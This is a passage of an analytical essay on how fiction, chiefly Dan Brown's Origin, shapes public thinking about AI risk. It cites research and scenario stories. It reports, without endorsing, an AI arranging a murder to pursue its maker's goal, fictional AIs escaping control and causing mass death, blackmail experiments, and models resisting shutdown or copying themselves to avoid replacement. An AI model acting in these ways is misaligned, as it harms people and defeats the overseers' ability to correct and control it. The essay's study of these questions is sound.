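He calls the merger obligate endosymbiosis, in which two species that cannot survive apart become one. The mitochondria that power our cells arose in a similar way from free-living bacteria. As evidence that it's happening again, he shows people with phones, headsets and earphones, and a child in a crib with a tablet. According to Zwart, he adds that people are already putting chips in their brains and predicts that phones, hearing aids and reading glasses will move inside the body within fifty years.

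These examples don't all support the same forecast. If carrying a phone everywhere counts as merging, most of Kirsch's audience had already merged with machines. His forecast is far bolder under his own definition, in which neither partner can survive alone. Brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals between a brain and a machine, are the obvious technology to watch, but a patient who types with an implant and could live without it would not meet that definition. For Kirsch's forecast to come true, large numbers of people would have to depend on such devices to stay alive.

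While the chart is on the screen, Langdon dismisses the idea of a *Terminator*-like war against humanity, then decides he is being naive and wonders how long it will be before machines like Winston start acting on their own wishes. (Zwart presents this as part of the forecast, but in the novel it is only Langdon's worry.) But Winston killed in pursuit of Kirsch's wishes, so Langdon is worried about the wrong failure, and a reader who takes the recording as the novel's lesson about AI will make the same mistake.

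Kirsch presents the merger as good news. The Humanist's review, *Origin: A Novel*, complained that Brown "just jumps to a rosy outcome" instead of giving the scientific argument he had led readers to expect. The merger also doesn't solve alignment, since joining a machine to a person doesn't determine the machine's goals. If Winston were implanted in someone's brain and still trying to draw the largest possible audience, it would be harder to switch off than it was in Barcelona.

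Brown had been much less kind to transhumanists in *Inferno* (2013). Its geneticist, Bertrand Zobrist, thinks overpopulation will destroy humanity and releases a virus that makes about a third of people infertile. Denison Forum, a Christian site, found the book controversial for its transhumanism and was surprised that it did not attack the Church. Zwart sees Zobrist and Kirsch as the same type, a scientific genius who antagonises the global establishment. But Zobrist alters people's bodies without asking them, while Kirsch only tells people what he expects to happen. Kirsch is also the murder victim rather than the villain, which makes his opinions easier to like.

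### What Brown said about AI

Before *Origin* was published, Brown told St. Louis Public Radio that he had known very little about AI when he started the book. He spent a year reading about it and visited the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. He said the scientists he spoke to "really disagree" about whether AI will be good for humanity. It might solve scarcity and pollution, or people might use it for harm. The harm in *Origin* doesn't come from people misusing AI. Brown was most interested in whether a self-aware machine, brought up alone in the dark, would invent stories about its creator.

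At the Frankfurt Book Fair that October, Brown asked whether we are naive to think that today's gods will still be here in a hundred years, according to TimesLIVE's *Collective consciousness to replace God*. He expected technology and AI to change our idea of the divine, with "some form of global consciousness" taking God's place. According to GeekWire, he also predicted that over the next decade people would become enormously interconnected and begin to find their spiritual experiences in one another.

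The decade in Brown's prediction ends in 2027. People are certainly very connected, but it's hard to say what observation would confirm the spiritual part. Brown did not say that anyone would worship an AI, and GeekWire's summary, in which religious belief inevitably gives way to "AI wisdom", goes beyond the remarks it quotes. The article then contrasts him with the physicist Max Tegmark, whose book *Life 3.0* (2017) warns against building a godlike AI even under full human control, because the controllers' noble goals might turn into terrible ones over a few generations. This is still not quite Winston's problem, but it at least concerns the goals a powerful machine is working towards.

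In WRVO's *Dan Brown Pits Creationism Against Science In His Latest Novel, 'Origin'* (2017), an NPR interview, Brown says the AI character "was a lot of fun" to write and then discusses God and science. In PBS's *Dan Brown on the mysteries and mayhem in his new thriller* (2025), while promoting *The Secret of Secrets*, he lists AI among his past subjects, with world population and the bloodline of Jesus, and calls human consciousness a bigger topic than any of them. In *The notion we're all alone in the world is an illusion* (2025), the Daily Express promised his reasons why AI can't replicate him, a question about novelists rather than safety.

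### Reviewers and religious critics

PBS reported that Brown's books had more than 250 million copies in print, in 56 languages. That total doesn't show how many people read *Origin*, but even a small fraction of it would be a large audience for a story about AI.

Several of the eleven reviews and essays, including the *Inquirer* commentary, treated *Origin* as a book about religion. Janet Maslin, in a *New York Times* review that ran in Gulf News as *Langdon returns with an AI friend in tow*, described a contest between creationism and science and expected the novel to cause as much controversy as *The Da Vinci Code*. National Catholic Register's *Again, Dan Brown?* objected to Kirsch's disdain for faith. My Jewish Learning's *Where Dan Brown's "Origin" Gets the Science / Religion Discussion Right…and Wrong* called the novel fun and said the science felt accurate, but doubted, as Langdon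 does, that the discovery would change the minds of many religious people.

Others discussed both God and the future of the species. The Humanist welcomed the rejection of God and then discussed the singularity, the point at which computers might no longer need us. Prasannarajan's *Science, religion and the future of species* (2017) opened with Nietzsche's death of God. Patheos' *Dan Brown's Origin* noted the forecast that AI will replace humans or combine with them, but focused more on denying that Christianity is in decline. The reviewer thought Brown had spent too much time in America and Europe.

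The Jakarta Post's *Origin written from outside Dan Brown's comfort zone* (2017) focused mainly on technology and saw little risk that the novel would offend religious communities. The German broadcaster DW presented the novel as Langdon's encounter with the future, and an essay in Thought Leader called Kirsch's speech the crux of what the book says about humans and technology. Bookreporter was gripped mostly by the promise of a secret that would change mankind.

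God, or what technology will do to humanity, is therefore a main theme in ten of the eleven pieces. This modestly supports the idea that *Origin* reached the public as a book about religion and the merger rather than about an AI that kills for its maker. Eleven pieces in English are a small sample, and counting the themes that critics took up doesn't show what they overlooked. These critics also had a good reason not to discuss Winston, since the killer's identity is the novel's last big surprise. Academic critics, who don't mind giving away an ending, do discuss it. Zwart describes Kirsch as a game piece that Winston sacrifices, and the studies by Dur-e-Shahwar and Hari Priya concentrate on Winston.

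Spoilers can't explain everything, though. Donohue wrote *Dan Brown's Fertile Imagination* as president of the Catholic League, which had protested against *The Da Vinci Code*. He gave *Origin* "a pass" because he believed it made no claim to be partly factual, although, as Zwart notes, it opens with a statement that all its art, architecture, locations, science and religious organisations are real. Donohue instead attacked the Frankfurt remarks, arguing that a global consciousness will never exist and that Brexit and Catalan separatism show the world moving the other way. He ends with Frankenstein's creature destroying its maker, which is nearly the plot of *Origin*, but he uses it to make a point about divine judgement.

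### John Lennox and Langdon's argument about codes

The Oxford mathematician John Lennox used the novel as a starting point for discussing AI in his book *2084* (2020). He explains in Mind Matters' *In Dan Brown's AI Hype Novel, the Hero Stumbles Onto God* that he read the novel because somebody had told him about Kirsch's plan. He was struck that Kirsch uses AI to answer life's big philosophical questions in a way that destroys religion. He was also interested in the philosophy behind turning humans into something more than human.

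Lennox was astonished that Langdon, the hero, then gives an argument for God. Langdon distinguishes patterns from codes. Nature produces patterns by itself, such as the hexagons of a honeycomb, but a code carries information, and Langdon says only a mind can create one. Since DNA is a code, he suspects some intelligence made it. The Patheos reviewer also liked this argument.

The argument's weak point is the claim that every code needs a mind. People wrote all the codes whose invention we know about, such as Morse code and sheet music. But the dispute is about whether DNA is an exception, so the argument can't assume that it isn't. In the story, Kirsch has just shown a simulation in which DNA forms without a designer, so Langdon needs to say what is wrong with the simulation.

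Robert Marks, who interviewed Lennox, concluded that Brown himself had been honest enough to arrive at a creator. Thought Leader instead treated Kirsch's forecast as Brown's own belief. Brown told NPR that he creates characters who argue two points of view, that he is "more agnostic", and that no reader would think he had a soft spot for creationism. His comments are strong evidence against Marks's reading. Thought Leader's is better supported, given how much Brown sounded like Kirsch in Frankfurt. Lennox was more careful than either and said it was hard to separate Brown's assumptions from those of his characters.

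### Science fiction viewers and mind uploading

Critics are a poor guide to what the wider public thinks about merging with machines. A survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024 is a better one, although it concerned films and television rather than Brown's novel. Researchers asked about mind uploading, the hypothetical copying of a human mind into a computer. This goes further than Kirsch's forecast, in which machines are put into people but human minds stay in their bodies.

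The researchers were testing cultivation, the gradual shaping of beliefs by repeated exposure to the same kind of media. Respondents reported how often they watched science fiction, from 0 (less than a few times a month) to 3 (nearly every day). Viewers also rated how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt. Psychologists call this absorption narrative transportation and think it lowers resistance to a story's claims. Everyone then rated their support for developing mind uploading from 0 to 4, and how likely people were to develop it from 0 to 3. Average support was 1.72, a little below the midpoint of 2.

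The analysis separated a direct link between viewing and opinion from an indirect link through immersion, and it accounted for how closely people followed science and technology news.

| Predictor | Support for mind uploading | Belief that people will develop it |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction viewing, direct link | 0.27 | Not significant |
| Science fiction viewing, through immersion | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.06 |
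| Science fiction viewing, total | 0.31 | Not significant |
| Following science news | 0.42 | 0.29 |

If these coefficients are in scale points, as is usual, a near-daily viewer would score about 0.93 points higher (3 × 0.31) on the five-point support scale than someone who hardly ever watched. Following science news also predicted both opinions, so fiction was not the only kind of media associated with enthusiasm.

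These results don't show that science fiction makes people want to upload their minds, because the survey recorded viewing and opinions at the same time. People who already liked the idea may have chosen to watch more science fiction. The researchers reasonably doubted that many people held views on uploading strong enough to affect their viewing habits, but a general love of technology could produce both the viewing and the support. The analysis adjusted for age, gender, income, education, race, politics, religion and total viewing, and the questions about news would capture only some of that enthusiasm. The immersion score also partly measures viewing, because people who rarely watched science fiction automatically got zero.

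The survey also didn't record which stories people had watched. In the *Black Mirror* episode "San Junipero", two dead lovers reunite in a simulated world, while in "White Christmas" a man keeps uploaded minds as prisoners. Even a frightening story might make uploading seem possible and exciting. Separating the effects of hopeful and frightening stories would take an experiment in which researchers decided who watched which.

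How important religion was to respondents did not predict their support for mind uploading or whether they thought people would develop it. Kirsch made the merger of humans and machines the climax of a broadcast against religion, but Valdespino, who feared that the forecast would harm believers and nonbelievers alike, may have judged the audience better.

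## The case that fiction misleads people about AI risk

People who think fiction misleads the public about AI disagree about the risk itself. Many AI safety researchers believe advanced AI could be catastrophic, and they complain that films make this look silly or direct people's fear at the wrong thing. Sceptics think the catastrophe is mostly imaginary and that safety researchers got the idea from films. Drezner's *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who described part of the AI safety community as "people who saw Terminator too many times".

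Both camps assume that films change what people believe, and only surveys and experiments can settle whether they do. But much of their case is about how people ought to reason, which readers can judge without such evidence.

### Fictional evidence

The best-known version of the safety researchers' complaint is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). The fallacy is to draw conclusions about the real world from events that an author made up. Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, says that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, the first thing people mentioned was *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

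He argues that people treat *The Terminator* as a precedent, as though it had happened on another planet much like Earth. When they hear "suppose we build a very smart AI", they reply that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if citing the fall of a medieval Italian city. He doesn't claim that audiences mistake films for prophecy, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date the machines start their nuclear war in the *Terminator* films.

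Yudkowsky admits to treating fiction as evidence himself. Someone had argued that connecting brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

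His most interesting argument is about which possibilities people consider in the first place. He measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. In Twenty Questions, 20 yes-or-no answers can pick out one thing from about a million (2^20 is 1,048,576). After 18 well-chosen questions only four candidates remain, so most of the evidence is needed just to get down to four. Someone who begins by asking whether AI will put us into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped the first 18 questions and started from a candidate that a scriptwriter chose for other reasons.

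Starting from a film also shapes which questions people ask, even when they argue against the film. Yudkowsky thinks *The Matrix* makes people picture robot armies and ask who would win, instead of asking how many kinds of mind an AI might have or how much the outcome depends on what its builders do at the start.

This goes too far if it means that nobody should take an idea from a novel. People have to get hypotheses from somewhere, and a bad source does no harm if they check the hypothesis properly. Yudkowsky's rule is milder than his title suggests. He accepts that people may say "Vinge chose to depict" a character in some way and give that choice as much weight as Vinge's judgement deserves. By this rule, Winston's murder plot is very weak evidence about AI. Brown spent a year reading about the subject, but he also needed a murderer for his story. The blackmail experiments at Anthropic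 are better evidence, despite their faults, because the models could have declined to blackmail anyone.

### The arithmetic of a story

A novelist has to decide what happens. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which a spaceman carries a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black disc with 45%. Nobody would read a novel like that, but a careful forecast has to look something like it. Each detail the novelist chooses lowers the chance that events will happen as told.

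The plot of *Origin* becomes less likely with each step it requires. Suppose it has six steps, each with a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The whole plot then has about a 12% chance. The 70% figure is invented, and it is too high for some of the steps.

| Step | Chance that the story has come true so far |
|---|---|
| An inventor builds an AI able to run such a plot | 70% |
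| He gives it a goal without limits | 49% |
| Nobody tests it properly | 34% |
| It settles on murder as the best plan | 24% |
| It persuades a stranger to do the shooting | 17% |
| Nobody notices until the inventor is dead | 12% |

The last figure is 0.7 to the sixth power, or 0.118. A reader who finds every step plausible may well conclude that the whole story is plausible, even though on these numbers it fails about seven times in eight.

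Extra detail tends to make this worse, because it makes a story feel more believable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely it was that both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break would happen. The second group gave higher estimates, even though a break for any reason must be at least as likely as a break accompanied by an invasion. Brown uses detail in the same way. Ávila has lost his family in a bombing and found comfort in a strange church, so it is easy to believe that he would shoot Kirsch, but each of these details is another thing that has to be true for the story to happen.

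The chance of an AI getting somebody killed is higher than the 12% chance of this one story, because many different stories can end in the same way. In a house with two cats and a toddler, the black cat is unlikely to knock over the vase while chasing a moth on a Tuesday, but the vase probably won't last the year. If there were six independent stories in which an AI causes a death, each with an 11.8% chance, the chance that at least one comes true would be 1 − 0.882^6, or about 53%. Some details, such as whether the killer is an admiral, also don't matter to the outcome.

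This reply has limits too, because stories about AI are rarely independent. Suppose all six begin with somebody building a sufficiently capable AI, and this step is 70% likely. The combined chance then falls to about 47%, and it could never exceed 70% however many stories people added. A sceptic who thinks the shared step is only 2% likely can accept every story on the list and still think the outcome very unlikely. The useful argument is therefore about the steps that all the stories share, such as whether a very capable AI would resist correction. The number of novels about it is irrelevant, since novelists copy one another, and good outcomes can also come about in many ways.

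In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom applied this kind of addition to the whole future of humanity. He wrote that one way to estimate our chances is to list the ways things could go wrong, give each a probability and subtract the total from one. The subtraction works only if no two disasters on the list can both happen. Each of his categories includes an entry for something unforeseen, which a film can't depict. He thought it would be misguided to put the total below 25%, but he called that a subjective opinion, and the figure covered all existential risks, not just AI.

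### Good-story bias

In the same paper Bostrom named the good-story bias, the tendency to judge a future more likely because it would make a good story. He reasoned that if our sense of what is realistic comes partly from films and novels, futures that make good stories will seem familiar and therefore likely. He asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity goes extinct without warning and nobody replaces it. He wrote that such an ending may be much more probable than one in which heroes fight off an army of robots, but it "wouldn't be much fun to watch".

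Someone who suspects this bias in themselves should therefore treat exciting scenarios as less likely and dull ones as more likely. Bostrom adds that this adjustment might raise their estimate of the total risk of extinction, because some of the deadliest endings never appear in stories.

The weak point in Bostrom's argument is that sceptics can use the good-story bias too. A future in which AI makes accountants somewhat faster and changes nothing else would make a dull film, so they can argue that AI will turn out to be an ordinary technology. Bostrom also had little evidence of how strong the bias is. He called research on how people perceive risk "active but rather messy", and cited one study in which people overestimated many everyday health risks and another which suggested that they estimate risks fairly rationally.

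The idea is more useful for identifying the parts of a story included for the audience's benefit. Winston explains its crimes to Langdon over the phone because a thriller needs a solution. The war in *The Terminator* is long and evenly matched because a short one would leave the hero with nothing to do. Readers and viewers can discount those parts without deciding anything about the risk as a whole.

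### The Terminator complaint

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, has complained about *The Terminator* for years. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures program, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that a Terminator appeared in every early article about the institute's work on AI risk. In January 2015 the institute published an open letter on making AI safe. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* found the letter remarkably even-handed and contrasted it with the alarming headlines about it from CNET and the BBC.

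The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* takes a typical headline, in which Stephen Hawking warns of the rise of the robots, and finds up to three mistakes in news stories like it.

A driverless car that hits a pedestrian does the same damage whether or not it feels anything, but the headline suggests that machines become dangerous when they become conscious. The institute worries about competent machines with the wrong goals, whereas the headline suggests that machines might turn evil. A dangerous AI also doesn't need a robot's body, because with an internet connection it could pay or manipulate people to serve its goals.

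Winston easily passes two of these tests, because it bears Kirsch no malice and has no body. It gets a man to do the shooting. The example also shows how fearing the wrong thing could put people at risk, since somebody watching for hatred and glowing red eyes would have trusted Winston completely and seen no reason to read its messages.

The institute has a good case against the pictures, but less evidence that they did any harm. It doesn't measure how many readers dismissed an article because of its Terminator picture, and some may have read the article because of the picture. Sometimes an armed robot is also a fair illustration. In July 2015 more than a thousand scientists and technologists signed a letter calling for a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. *Robot Weapons* (Kaplan, 2015) noted that much of the online coverage used stills from the *Terminator*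 films. The stills exaggerate, but the letter was about machines that kill people. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young point out in an article for Good Authority that campaigners against these weapons call them "killer robots" to get attention, which makes it hard for them to object to the image.

### Misdirected debate and regulation

In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, published *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which summarises four workshops it held in Cambridge and London with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. More than 150 people took part, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and politicians. They thought popular stories in the English-speaking West concentrate too much on humanlike machines and extremes of hope and fear.

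The report gives practical reasons for this. Films need actors, which favours AI characters with human bodies. Conflict holds an audience better than a contented society does. Studios pay for films that resemble earlier successes. Newspapers in a hurry use stock pictures, and in Britain the picture for an article on AI safety is usually of the Terminator.

The report warns of several kinds of harm. False fears could draw attention from existing problems, such as biased decisions and the loss of privacy. Researchers have tested whether stories of catastrophe do this. False fears could also lead a government to regulate something harmless or stifle something useful. False hopes do damage too, because investors and voters lose patience when the promised machine fails to appear. Critics of nuclear power were still quoting the 1954 promise of electricity "too cheap to meter" decades later.

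These claims are reasonable, but they reflect what a large group of well-informed people thought likely. The Royal Society mostly writes that stories "can" or "may" have these effects, and it doesn't identify a law or a research budget that a film about AI distorted. Some participants even thought that frightening images of nuclear power had helped, because they encouraged the people who worked on it to take safety seriously.

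The report's view of which fears are false is also out of date. It says that popular stories concentrate on things that are either a very small part of AI research or "decades if not centuries away". Eight years later, anyone can have conversations like those in *Her*, and AI does much of the work of improving AI. The report also mentions an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, in which control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI. Safety researchers worry about loss of control, so these films seem to address the right subject even where their villains are mistaken choices.

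Ed Finn, who founded the Center for Science and the Imagination at Arizona State University, made a narrower complaint the same year. He wrote in the *New York Times* that fear of rogue machines is "a dangerous way to think about A.I.", because stories influence our decisions about how these systems should operate. Carpenter and Young replied with a survey in which films about killer robots seemed to matter only to keen science fiction fans. Finn also said that people who are always looking over their shoulders for killer robots are "not looking ahead to discern the outcomes we might actually want", according to ASU News' *Center for Science and the Imagination and Open Technology Institute launch* (2018).

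Finn objects to repeating the same few plots, not to science fiction itself. In *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence policy?*, Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023) reviewed almost 100 recent works as part of a search for themes that suit AI's near future better than the killer robot does. In *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, Finn (2025) describes how his center commissions stories about possible near futures. If the problem is a shortage of plots, more fiction is a sensible remedy, and this part of the case against fiction applies only to the fiction that most people happen to see.

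### "It is just science fiction"

Sceptics use the same observations against the safety researchers. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), a reply to Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes that machines which disastrously misread human wishes are a common trope in science fiction, then argues that the worry depends on mistaken ideas about intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that people dream up disasters in a "probability-free zone" (*Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*). Yudkowsky says nearly the same about novelists, and it is a fair objection to anyone who describes a catastrophe in detail without saying how likely it is.

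But a claim's resemblance to fiction is not evidence that it is false. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and by 1945 they existed. Even Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the greatest nuclear physicist of his day, called atomic energy "moonshine" in 1933. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. Wells also wrote about time travel in *The Time Machine*, so an idea's appearance in his fiction is not evidence that it is true either.

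The resemblance could matter indirectly, by weakening appeals to expert opinion. *There Is No A.I.*, an essay reposted on the Lifeboat Foundation's site, says that *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* have become "an almost religious mythology" among computer scientists who grew up with them. If so, the number of computer scientists who fear AI is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them may have got the fear from the same films. This doesn't affect the argument about instrumental goals, which a person who has never seen a film can check step by step. Bender (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the idea of thinking machines back through Asimov and *R.U.R.* That history doesn't affect the argument either, because an idea's origins can explain why people find it easy to believe but not whether they should.

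Some sceptics also suspect that safety researchers disown fiction because it embarrasses them. The blog post *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008) quotes a reader, Jim Fehlinger, who called this the "latest gambit" of hard-core futurists. Disowning fiction may well have been convenient, but Yudkowsky's rule also prevents him from citing a frightening novel in his own support.

A better recent criticism concerns the evidence. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that believers in AI risk now turn real experiments into horror stories. The historian Yuval Noah Harari often retells the story of GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker as proof that AI can manipulate people. He usually leaves out that the researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone and had given it an account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown. They also reminded it of its plan when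 it lost track.

The essay makes a similar complaint about Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the methods behind modern AI. In July 2025 Hinton told an audience in London about a chatbot that had copied itself to another server to avoid replacement, and said it "really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta found transcripts from Apollo Research in which testers had ordered a chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost". Hinton told the magazine that his source was a document from Anthropic, so he may have had a different test in mind. Still, he attributed wants to a machine, a habit the Future of Life Institute had tried to discourage.

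Hinton replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will treat survival as an instrumental goal. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that people don't behave like this, since someone you send for coffee doesn't start gathering the world's resources. That is true, but that person also wants other things, such as friends and a clear conscience, and nobody yet knows how to make sure that a machine has anything similar. Mitchell also likes the science fiction writer Ted Chiang's suggestion that the single-minded AI of these fears is really a portrait of the corporation. If corporations do behave that way, they are a real example of something powerful pursuing one goal at other people's expense, which makes the fear more reasonable.

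Mitchell's essay concludes that AI won't develop a will to live unless we tell it to. In it, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo says that only something with a precarious body to maintain could really care about surviving. He may be right, but a system can pursue a goal without caring about it, as a heat-seeking missile does. In Palisade's first shutdown trials, o3 usually interfered with the shutdown even though nobody had told it to finish its task at all costs. Clearer instructions removed most of the interference, which supports the essay's view that the wording of a test matters a great deal. But Mitchell also allows that an AI with access to your bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing", in which case it makes little difference to the account's owner whether the AI has desires.

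Other sceptics want to replace the story of the rogue machine with one about people. Sanguinetti (2026), in *We're talking about AI all wrong*, objects to portraying AI as an autonomous, alien force and prefers to call it a tool that humans guide. This is a useful correction to *The Terminator*, but a poor description of a program that disables a timer and then admits that its user wouldn't have wanted it to. Ali Crawford of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) thinks the danger lies in corporate systems that quietly change how people behave. According to CSET's *Science Fiction Won't Kill You, but the Terms of Service Will* (2025), she draws this lesson from *Black Mirror*, *Her* and the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*. Her conclusion may be right, but Yudkowsky's objection applies to invented companies as much as to invented robots.

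## The case that fiction helps people think about AI risk

In the film *Transcendence*, Johnny Depp plays a scientist whose mind ends up in a computer. While it was in cinemas in spring 2014, the scientists Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek used it as an occasion to write about AI for newspaper readers. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, they conceded that such a film makes it tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, but thought that doing so might be "our worst mistake in history".

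They took very little from the film itself. Depp's character uses "transcendence" to mean machines repeatedly improving their own design, which I. J. Good had described in 1965, and the four added that this might happen differently in reality. They argued that such machines are possible because no physical law stops matter from computing better than a brain does. Their argument passes Yudkowsky's test, because an editor could delete every mention of the film without losing any of the reasoning.

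The article also contains a very short science fiction story of its own. Aliens send word that they will arrive in a few decades, and humanity replies, "OK, call us when you get here". The joke makes the neglect of AI safety easy to see, but it assumes that superintelligence is as certain to arrive as aliens who have announced their visit. Many sceptics in 2014 doubted that it would arrive at all.

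The article had already run in the Huffington Post as *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*. According to *Complacency in the face of AI risk*, published by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), three of the article's four authors advised the centre. The article named CSER as one of the few places doing serious research on the problem, so its authors had some interest in making that research look urgent. Nobody seems to have measured whether it changed any minds.

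### Why a story might explain more than an argument

A film helps in a small way if it gets people to read a newspaper article, but defenders of fiction make the larger claim that a story can explain a danger better than a plain argument can. Most people will never read a paper on instrumental goals, and many who do will soon forget the definition. Readers of *Origin* watch Winston, an AI, help Langdon find the password because the broadcast can't go out without it. They then learn that Winston had Langdon's friend shot, also for the sake of the broadcast. By the end, they have followed an argument about goals without meeting a technical term.

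Detail also makes a claim easier to argue with. The six steps in *Origin*'s plot make the whole story unlikely, but they let doubters say which step they doubt. One person might accept that Kirsch could build Winston but think someone would have tested it. Another might think a stranger would never shoot a man because of some messages. "AI might seek power" doesn't lay out any steps, so these two people could disagree about it for years without finding out why.

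A story can be useful even to someone who is sure it won't come true. Nobody running a fire drill expects a real fire to happen exactly as rehearsed, but people still learn where the stairs are. The story does have to be roughly right, though. A drill that sends people towards a blocked exit is worse than no drill, and a film about hateful robots may mislead people in the same way.

### AI stories as metaphors

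One defence of AI stories is that they aren't forecasts at all. Hermann (2020), in *Beware of fictional AI narratives*, reads *Ex Machina* as a film about suppression and deception in a male-dominated world. The head of a technology company builds robots that look like women and keeps them locked up, and one of them deceives a young employee to get out. Viewers will learn little about robots from the film, because nobody can build robots like these, but they may learn quite a lot about powerful men who design women to their own taste.

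Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, goes further, arguing that literal readings of fiction do damage. Her title comes from the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), whose characters call robots "mecha" and living things "orga". In the film, a corporation keeps trying to turn a fairy tale into a product while rising seas flood cities, and Heffernan thinks the real AI industry is doing much the same. She also traces the idea of AI as an existential risk to fiction, though an idea with fictional origins can still be correct.

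*Origin* suits this kind of reading too. Winston counts only viewers, ConspiracyNet publishes whatever Winston leaks to it, and a murder draws more than 200 million people to a science lecture. The novel's depiction of the attention business is quite perceptive, and would be even if nobody ever built a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky's complaint about fictional evidence doesn't apply to metaphors, because a metaphor makes no prediction. But a metaphor also gives nobody a reason to worry, or to stop worrying, about the machines themselves. A story can be both a metaphor and a prediction. In 2013 it was easy to take *Her* as a film about loneliness, but now that people form attachments to chatbots, it has turned out to be about chatbots as well.

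### Stories that try to be accurate

Writers of scenario fiction do want readers to take the machines literally. Tegmark wrote an early example for a wide readership, "The Tale of the Omega Team", which opens *Life 3.0*, a book published a few weeks before *Origin*. In the tale, a group inside a technology company secretly builds Prometheus, an AI that is very good at designing AI. The team keeps Prometheus off the internet, earns its first money from online piecework, then makes animated films, and later runs news channels that gradually shift public opinion. By the end the team effectively governs the planet, and Prometheus has done everything they wanted.

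In the first version of the tale, Prometheus obeys the Omegas, so the story is about who controls it. Later in the book, Tegmark changes the plot so that Prometheus escapes, in one version by imitating a team member's dead wife. One fault of fiction is that readers may treat a story as a precedent, and they are less likely to do so after seeing Prometheus obey in one version and escape in another. The tale's weakness is its premise that the Omegas, like Kirsch, are secretly far ahead of everybody else.

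*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, begins with an ordinary training run at a big company that produces a much more capable model than anyone expected. The model has read a lot about AI, including stories about "Clippy", an AI that turns the world into paperclips. (The original Clippy was the paperclip that offered unwanted help in Microsoft Office.) It concludes that it might be Clippy and starts behaving accordingly. Branwen linked the technical steps to real research papers, so readers can check whether a model could do each one. The papers support the individual steps, but Branwen had to invent how one leads to the next.

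Other authors have also included evidence with their stories. P. W. Singer and August Cole's thriller *Burn-In* (2020) has endnotes on the technology its characters use. In *AI 2041* (2021), the novelist Chen Qiufan wrote ten stories, and Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google in China, followed each with an essay on its technology. Brown's opening statement that the science in *Origin* is real gives readers much less to check.

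Yudkowsky had spent years telling people not to argue from fiction, but *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, has a long story in the middle. In the story, a company called Galvanic runs an AI named Sable on an enormous number of chips to work on hard maths problems. Sable reasons in a form that its makers can't read, and decides to escape their control. It gets copies of itself out and recruits people who mostly don't know who they are working for. Later it releases an engineered disease and becomes indispensable to the people fighting the disease, and in the end everyone dies.

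Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect events to match the Sable story in detail. They argue that people can sometimes predict an ending without predicting the route. For example, an ice cube in hot water will melt, though nobody can say where each molecule will go. The comparison explains why a mistake about Sable wouldn't refute the book. It doesn't show that the predicted ending is right, because people know from experience that ice melts in hot water but have no experience with superintelligence. Support for the ending has to come from the argument in the rest of the book, and a reader who finishes it convinced may not know whether the argument or the story persuaded them.

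### How *AI 2027* works

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) went further than these writers by publishing a story, *AI 2027*, as a forecast that others could check. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, had written a rougher scenario in 2021. He got many things wrong but correctly predicted American controls on AI chip exports, training runs costing $100 million and models that reason in writing. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, he founded the AI Futures Project to produce the sequel. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material to make it more readable.

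AI 2027 was written one period at a time, starting with 2025, until the story reached an ending. Its writers then discarded that draft and started again. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. For 2025 and 2026, it mostly extends existing trends in computing power and test scores. Its writers admit that it is much less grounded after that, because by then AI is speeding up AI research.

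The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, with a Chinese rival, DeepCent, close behind. OpenBrain uses each model to help build the next. The story gives the resulting speedup as a multiplier. At 1.5, the company makes as much progress on its methods in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's research multiplier |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 |
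| January 2027 | 3 |
| August 2027 | 25 |
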